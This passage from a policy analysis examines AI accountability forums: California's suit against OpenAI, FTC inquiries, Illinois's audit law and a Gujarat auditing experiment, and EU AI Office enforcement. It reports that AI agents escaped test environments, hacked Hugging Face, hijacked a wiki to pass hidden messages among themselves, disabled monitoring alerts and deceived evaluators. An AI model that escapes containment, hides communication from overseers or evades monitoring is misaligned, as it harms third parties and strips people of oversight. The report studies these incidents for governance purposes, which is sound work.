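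The order to change practices could matter more than the money. A judge could require specific safeguards for OpenAI's testing, which the company could not rewrite, and punish it for ignoring them. The judge would also be in the uncomfortable position of deciding how to contain an AI model, probably after hearing competing experts.

### Which facts are in dispute

No court has ruled on any of this. The complaint makes its factual allegations "on information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a plaintiff expects to prove later. But OpenAI has already admitted several of the most important ones. It has acknowledged that its models escaped, attacked Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that its staff saw signs of trouble in May and June but did not stop the tests. It has also admitted that it deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the tests would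 measure what the models could really do.

California describes the attack as the foreseeable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's technical report instead calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

Switching off safeguards is not reckless in itself, because a company that tests only the restricted version of a model won't learn how dangerous the unrestricted one is. OpenAI's safety framework depends on knowing this. But a company that removes the safeguards from a model chosen for its hacking ability needs a very secure place to test it. The strongest evidence against OpenAI is that some of its staff knew in May that the test environment was leaking.

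### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied in a statement, quoted by Boone and Smalley, that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to, and that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found.

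The technical report is substantial and contains admissions that a more cautious company might have left out, such as the finding that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. It also sets out plans for tighter network controls, more monitoring and a centralised incident response process. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The omission of the employees' reasoning matters more for accountability, because outsiders would particularly like to know why staff thought it was safe to continue after the alert on 27 June.

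Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mowshowitz found it far more revealing than OpenAI's report. As its title indicates, however, it covers what the agents did and thought, so the public still depends mainly on OpenAI for an account of what its managers and staff decided.

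The notices to affected organisations are harder to assess from outside. In July OpenAI (2026) said it was working with external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check the impact on other third parties. In September the press reported further targets, including an Australian government health database and the University of New Mexico's digital library. OpenAI may have warned these organisations well before the press found out, but only OpenAI and the organisations would know.

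OpenAI is right that the problem is industry-wide. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement. In October ABC News reported that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Boone notes that Bonta's suit names only OpenAI, and anyone who wants common safety standards might reasonably prefer a rule that covers every developer to a court order against OpenAI alone.

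The complaint of unfair treatment is still a weak defence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the intrusion the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models, so it is a natural place for a prosecutor to begin. The deception claim is also about OpenAI's own statements, and its rivals' accidents have no bearing on whether those statements were true. The statement did not dispute the figure of 80 or explain what OpenAI had withheld from the subpoenas and why.

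### The Federal Trade Commission and other forums

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has been using similar general powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The inquiry began that summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

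Testimony could supply what OpenAI's publications lack, because investigators can ask follow-up questions when an executive gives a vague answer under oath. However, the FTC keeps most of its investigations confidential, so the public may learn little for a long time. The agency also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order first, and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

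The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that a coalition of 15 states also wants answers. It describes the model behind the attack as one that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI says that an internal-only research model was responsible for much of the activity. If OpenAI is correct, some of the officials questioning it lacked a basic fact about the intrusion. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to users. Herbosch (2026) says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable under the Act.

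The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by four non-profit organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It is dated four days before California's complaint and uses the same court and the same consumer law. OpenAI's objection about being singled out therefore does not apply to this case. Unlike the attorney general, the non-profits must show that they lost money or property themselves, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs.

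### Whether several forums are better than one

Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, described what can go wrong when an organisation faces many demands for accountability. In *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), he separated five things that people mean by the word:

- transparency, or revealing the facts
- liability, or facing consequences
- controllability, or doing what those in charge want
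- responsibility, or following the rules
- responsiveness, or meeting the needs and demands of the people served

An organisation that tries to satisfy all of these at once, or keeps switching between them, may satisfy nobody. Koppell called this "multiple accountabilities disorder". His main example was ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The US government, businesses and ordinary internet users pressed it for different things.

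For OpenAI, the clearest conflict is between transparency and liability. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report from a month later, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both were useful to publish, but other developers' lawyers will have noticed that both are now evidence against the company.

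OpenAI already shows some signs of defensive disclosure. The technical report leaves out the employees' reasoning, and the state says it received heavily edited answers to its subpoenas. But OpenAI published its most damaging admissions in August, when a lawsuit was easy to foresee, and kept publishing after Bonta opened his investigation. It may also have withheld material for other reasons, such as security or staff privacy. The evidence suggests that legal risk makes companies more careful about what they write down and release, but doesn't show that it makes them stop doing either.

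Conflicting instructions have been less of a problem so far. California, the coalition of states and the FTC all appear to want much the same information about incidents and safeguards, and one complete list would largely satisfy them. The non-profits' demands could conflict with California's. The non-profits declare in their complaint that the companies "must be stopped", while California praises in its complaint what AI could achieve if companies develop it safely. OpenAI could satisfy the state with better safeguards and still lose to the non-profits. However, both cases are before the same court, which can avoid issuing contradictory orders.

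Despite these drawbacks, the extra forums have closed a gap. SB 53 did not entitle California to a report on the break-in, and the office that receives such reports cannot ask follow-up questions. The attorney general could ask them, so the public learned of the alleged 80 losses of control. If SB 53 had been the only law available, that number would probably still be confidential, if anyone outside OpenAI knew it at all.

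The danger Koppell identified is therefore a reason to divide the work better, not to have fewer forums. One model is American aviation, where pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration waives its penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reported an escape like the one in May, but not one that let the tests run until its agents attacked another company.

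If the forum is the attorney general and the court, then obligation, information and debate count as exercised, because OpenAI had to answer the subpoenas and did. The state considers those answers badly incomplete. Judgment and sanction are required by law but unused, because no court has yet ruled on the complaint.

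## Outside audits and the Illinois audit law

California's attorney general is trying to establish in court, months after the event, what happened inside OpenAI. An audit is supposed to bring a qualified outsider into the company earlier, while problems can still be fixed. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, and the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire one by the end of 2026. But "audit" can mean at least three different jobs, and the Illinois law mainly covers one of them.

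### Three jobs called auditing

The break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the difference. A *model test* measures what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might have shown before July that OpenAI's models could hack into another company. Such a test requires access to the model itself, preferably with its safeguards off, and ideally to its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers).

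A *compliance audit* checks whether the company followed its own rules. The auditor would ask whether the on-call staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June had the authority to do so. The auditor would need internal logs and decision records, as well as interviews with staff, but might need little access to the model.

An *adequacy review* judges whether the rules are good enough. A reviewer might find that everyone at OpenAI followed procedure and still conclude that a company should not test the models that are best at hacking on a network with a route to the internet. This kind of review requires all the access described above, plus a standard from outside the company, which is harder to get.

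An auditor can be right about what they examined but draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this an "abstraction error" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. For instance, testers might clear a company's main chatbot without examining an internal model that has far wider permissions. The company might relax a filter the week after the audit. Or its public service might be very secure while its model weights are stored on a badly protected server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

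### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It is the third state law to follow the template California and New York used, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and it covers the same companies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the state passed it despite strong opposition from the Trump administration.

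The audit requirement is the new part of the Illinois law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required an audit, and an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar duty, which lawmakers later removed. California and New York now require companies only to describe how they use third parties to assess risk. Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

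The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first report might not appear until 2029.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Illinois does not license auditors, and a developer can rehire the same one indefinitely. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

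The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, though Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the whole Act. Section 10 deals with safety frameworks, release-day reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so the audit would not cover whether a company had hidden an incident from the state, unless the company's framework also promised to report it.

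Section 10 still covers more than paperwork. It requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor has to examine the developer's conduct. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which ought to mean that the auditor checks whether the company's public claims about its models are true. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real power. But the auditor has no mandate to say that the framework itself is too weak.

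The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act does not mention interviews or access to models. A lawyer could argue that "materials" includes models, but it would be harder to argue that it includes interviews with engineers.

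The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet agreed on sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Unless that changes by 2028, the first auditors will largely decide for themselves what good practice is, and developers will have a lot of freedom to choose among those auditors.

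The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for more, the Act lets them see the report "with redactions", so they have no clear right to the full text. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently thought officials might hold unredacted copies.

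An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty by itself. Under the Act, a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor's finding that a company ignored its framework would give the attorney general most of the evidence for a case. But the attorney general would still have to bring that case, possibly using a report with the crucial pages blacked out. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

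One clause protects the audit against a weaker federal law. Illinois may let companies comply with federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules include equivalent independent audits. (Congress could still override the whole Act.)

### Reviewers who come by invitation

Until 2028, outside reviewers depend on companies to invite them. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer gets. Contracts were confidential and negotiated case by case, and some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often changed their systems afterwards without inviting anyone back.

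METR has had some of the best access. When Anthropic wrote a report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR (2025) saw the unredacted text and a draft of a critical review by an internal Anthropic team. It also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk, but distinguished this kind of review from one in which METR itself would build the case for or against safety.

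Two more reviews followed in 2026. In March METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, one from February and one that Anthropic had revised, and published both reviews with a list of the differences. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was mostly favourable, though METR thought additional analysis would improve the report in places. In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot require such answers.

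Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a larger exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and study non-public evidence about how well the companies could control AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report. According to a summary reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but otherwise had no editorial control.

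METR expected rogue deployments (agents running without permission) to become substantially more robust over the following months. By late May, OpenAI's models were getting out of their test environment. The forecast was good, but it gave nobody outside the companies the power to demand that they act on it.

The experience of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, shows how much outside audits depend on time. In 2025 Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version or even use it internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had largely fixed the underlying fault before release. In early 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's outputs referred to being tested so often that Apollo thought it would learn little without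 long further experiments. Anthropic released the model anyway and again disclosed what Apollo had said.

Anthropic's record here is fairly good, but it made all of those choices itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not. METR doesn't charge AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fee to lose, but it does need them to give it access again. That gives a reviewer a reason to be tactful, even if it never acts on it.

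### Grading how much an audit proves

A clean audit can come from three people testing a chatbot for three weeks or from a large team working inside the company for years. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
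| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an outside connection, some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
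| 3, high | Several years | Every model and any decision the auditors want to examine | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Unknown ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies, and they count METR's work on Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and they suggest it might one day be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

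Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR and Apollo, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits, so readers should treat the strength of its support for audits with some caution. But the paper also recommends measures that auditors rarely request, including a public body with the power to disqualify them.

The Illinois law does not specify an audit level, so a few weeks of reading documents might satisfy it. But the auditor must describe the methods and information used, which should let outsiders work out roughly how thorough the audit was. The fines also look small compared with audit prices. A company that skipped the audit would risk at most $1 million the first time, about what a level 2 audit costs.

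### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its air and water pollution.

The system worked very badly despite respectable safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors evidently saved money by not measuring anything. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely read them. The industry went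 to court to have the audits abolished because nobody followed them up, but lost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. The other plants carried on as before. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants by lot.
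- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more.

The researchers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without telling those auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% of the plants exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

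The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the central fund paid them. So the improvement came from changing the system so that lying no longer helped firms get hired, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The new arrangement also reduced pollution, mainly water pollution. About six months after the last audit, average pollution at the plants using it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst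 polluters. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

The trial tested all four parts together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They suspect some parts would fail alone. For example, an auditor chosen by lot could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings. The researchers have since promoted their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

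### What carries over to AI

The Illinois system looks much more like the one that failed in Gujarat than the one that worked.

| | Gujarat before the trial | Gujarat trial | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Researchers, by lot | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | Nobody |
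| Limit on rehiring | Three years in a row | The lot decides | None |
| Penalty for a false report | Loss of licence | Loss of licence | None in the Act |

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think such a ban is necessary but insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but this December the companies in the White House accord are hiring auditors themselves.

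Illinois has one advantage over Gujarat, where auditors reported to a regulator that expected their reports to be false. Illinois's lead auditors must sign their reports, and the public can read at least part of them. A journalist who catches a well-known firm approving nonsense could do the firm real damage.

Re-checks are harder to transfer to AI. They worked in Gujarat because two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. No such number defines when an AI model is safe enough. Two honest auditors could have disagreed about whether OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the state paid auditors for matching the re-check, it would partly reward them for guessing the second auditor's opinion.

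How much this matters depends on the type of assessment. A model test is in one way easier to repeat than a smoke reading, because the company can keep an exact copy of the model, while the smoke disperses. Models that recognise tests complicate this, however. Much of a compliance audit can also be re-checked, because it covers facts such as whether the safety committee met before the release. Adequacy reviews are mostly judgment, so a second opinion would mainly help to expose disagreement.

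Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations know enough to audit a frontier developer, so a lottery would draw from very few auditors. It would still stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for being too strict, which was probably the lottery's main use in Gujarat. Developers would object to letting a randomly chosen outsider near their model weights, and the state would have to vet the auditors first.

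Central payment of auditors looks easiest to copy. Illinois is already set to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, and legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge. But honest audit reports alone may not change much. The plants in Gujarat that cut their pollution faced a regulator that could switch off their electricity, whereas a frontier developer in Illinois will face a fine of $1 million.

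### Do audits only certify paperwork?

Critics say audits produce certificates rather than safety, and plenty of evidence supports them. Enron's and Wirecard's auditors approved accounts that hid enormous frauds. Brundage and colleagues themselves cite both cases and warn that AI audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

They reply that auditors should do more than read documents. At level 2, auditors would rerun some of the company's own tests to check the results, try to break its safeguards, and ask staff how decisions are really made. They would choose their own methods and widen the inquiry when they found something odd. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would assume the worst. Their conclusions would lapse when the company changed the system they had examined. METR's practice offers some support for this approach, since its reviewers challenge a company's reasoning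 as well as checking that the documents exist.

This answers the objection to audits in general, but not to the audits Illinois will get, because the Act allows thorough audits without requiring them. An auditor who has to compete for the contract may find that thoroughness doesn't help win it.

Even a routine compliance audit can be useful, though. In the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could only argue about the wording of OpenAI's framework. An auditor with access to internal documents could have checked how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before they wanted to release the model.

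If the auditor and the Illinois attorney general are together treated as the forum, obligation and information are required by law but will go unused until 2028. Debate is at the developer's discretion, because the Act entitles the auditor to materials but doesn't require the developer to answer questions. Judgment and sanction are required by law but have not been used, and a company will be judged mainly against its own framework.

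## The European Union's AI Office and its enforcement powers

In Illinois, a private auditor will examine the company and the attorney general may act on the findings, while the European Union has given both jobs to one public authority. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and test models. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, take a model off the European market or impose a fine. The rules also cover companies based outside the EU if they offer a model there (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

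No American state has powers this broad over frontier developers, but by early December the Commission was known to have used only its power to request information.

### From a request to a fine

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission or its AI Office can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests from August onwards |
| 92 | Evaluate a model | None |
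| 93 | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send another, and continued failure to respond can lead to a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Article 101 also allows a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

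RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* gives two reasons the Office can evaluate a model. The first is to check whether the developer is complying, if the documents the Office obtained don't settle the matter. The second is to investigate an EU-wide risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, outside experts can do the testing, and the Commission can ask for source code as well as ordinary access to the model.

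The powers partly depend on each other. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so it cannot yet give such an order to anyone. It could restrict or recall a model without an evaluation, but would have trouble justifying such a severe step. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a gentler route, in which the Office can hold a structured dialogue where the developer offers commitments, and the Commission can then make these binding.

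### How the Code of Practice supplies a standard

The Act's own safety standard is short. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. An official couldn't easily tell from this wording whether, say, three weeks of testing was enough.

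The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, asks a developer to write a safety framework, define levels of risk, justify which levels it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), they have committed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Code also sets deadlines of five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

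Signing is voluntary, and a developer that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that hasn't signed has the same legal duties. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it must meet them "another way". It must also convince the Commission that its alternative is adequate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines warn companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta declined to sign that year, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

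The Code differs from the pledges that developers gave the White House because a company that withdraws from the Code is still bound by the Act unless it leaves the European market.

### The information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" but was more complicated than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

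Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the safety questions covered:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

More than 30 companies received requests in August, but according to Euractiv those requests were about copyright. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received the safety questions, without naming them. She said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen points out that the Commission was also in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it would not say whether either had received a formal request. The Act requires every request to set a deadline, but Virkkunen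 is not reported to have said what it was.

By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their models' break-ins that summer. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a minor site relaying Euronews. In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

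The question about the number of incidents matters because California says it asked OpenAI for a similar list and never got one. In Europe, OpenAI could be fined just for leaving incidents out of its answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's requests for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

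### Warnings, and reports that came late or not at all

The Commission's public language has been much tougher than its actions. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. "The AI Act is fully enforced", he said, as Cornelißen quotes him. "Enforceable" would have been more accurate, since the Commission had not evaluated a model, issued an order or fined anyone. (The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, but the power to evaluate under Article 92 belongs to the AI Office.)

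Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office should be more active. He complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Euractiv, however, has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

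OpenAI announced the break-in a day after learning that its agents were responsible. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI could have notified the AI Office several days after telling the public and still been on time. In that case, Benifei's complaint is more about the AI Office having to wait for the company's report than about OpenAI breaking a rule.

Two other incidents give him a stronger case. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that Brussels has admitted OpenAI never submitted the report the Act required. In the spring, OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and filled it with about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it in September. The company did file a report on the wiki, but Regnier wouldn't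 say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the date matters most because the Act requires developers to report without undue delay.

The wiki also shows a gap in the Code's deadlines. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm there, so neither the five-day nor the fifteen-day deadline clearly applies. California's law has a similar weakness. Europe's general duty to report is broader, but a developer can dispute what counts as a serious incident.

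The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models, along with a tool for whistleblowers. These give it some chance of hearing about an incident that the developer has missed or kept quiet.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

All these incidents happened during tests, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. This gives OpenAI an obvious defence, since it attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to an unreleased research model.

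The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't reached a consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

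The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a model that can break into another company's servers is dangerous before anyone can buy it. Courts may still prefer the narrower reading because the exemption is in the text. OpenAI could also argue that it can't be fined for what happened in May and July, before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, although the duties had applied for a year.

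Even if the Commission wins both arguments, some of its powers would be of little use. It can't withdraw a model from a market where nobody sold it. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can also say it has shut down the troublesome model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators clarify which measures they can require, such as restricting internet access until the developer has solved its safety problems. Restricting internet access would have addressed the cause of the trouble far better than a recall.

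### Who decides what counts as safe

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Maria Federica Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces the law using definitions it has little power over. The Code of Practice lists the stages at which developers must disclose something, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and how to describe it.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a dangerous request in a test of its abilities, the testers can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to help. OpenAI cautiously counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model had the ability. A developer that counted refusals as failures would make its model look less dangerous, and an official comparing the two reports might not realise that the difference came from the scoring.

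Three civil society groups make a similar case in an open letter signed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others. According to Uuk's summary, the groups argue that the EU needs staff and tools to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

Benifei answers that the law already allows this. The Office "can obtain model access, run independent evaluations", he told Soares, and the Commission can then require changes. The legal position is also better than the objection implies because the AI Act, unlike SB 53, itself contains a duty to assess and reduce risks. The Commission can therefore find a framework inadequate even if the developer followed it in full. This would provide the adequacy review that the Illinois audit lacks.

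However, an evaluation only partly addresses Martino Lena's concern. Independent testers could rescore Astra's refusals and find out what the model can do, but testing couldn't establish how much danger is acceptable, and the Commission has yet to reject any developer's answer. Lena wants the Office to publish its own list of the points where developers make such judgments, so that companies have to explain each one and outsiders can compare them. This would be inexpensive and useful, though someone would still have to decide which explanations are good enough. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside the companies.

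### A small office

The Office has few people to evaluate models independently. The unit responsible had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In late September, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026).

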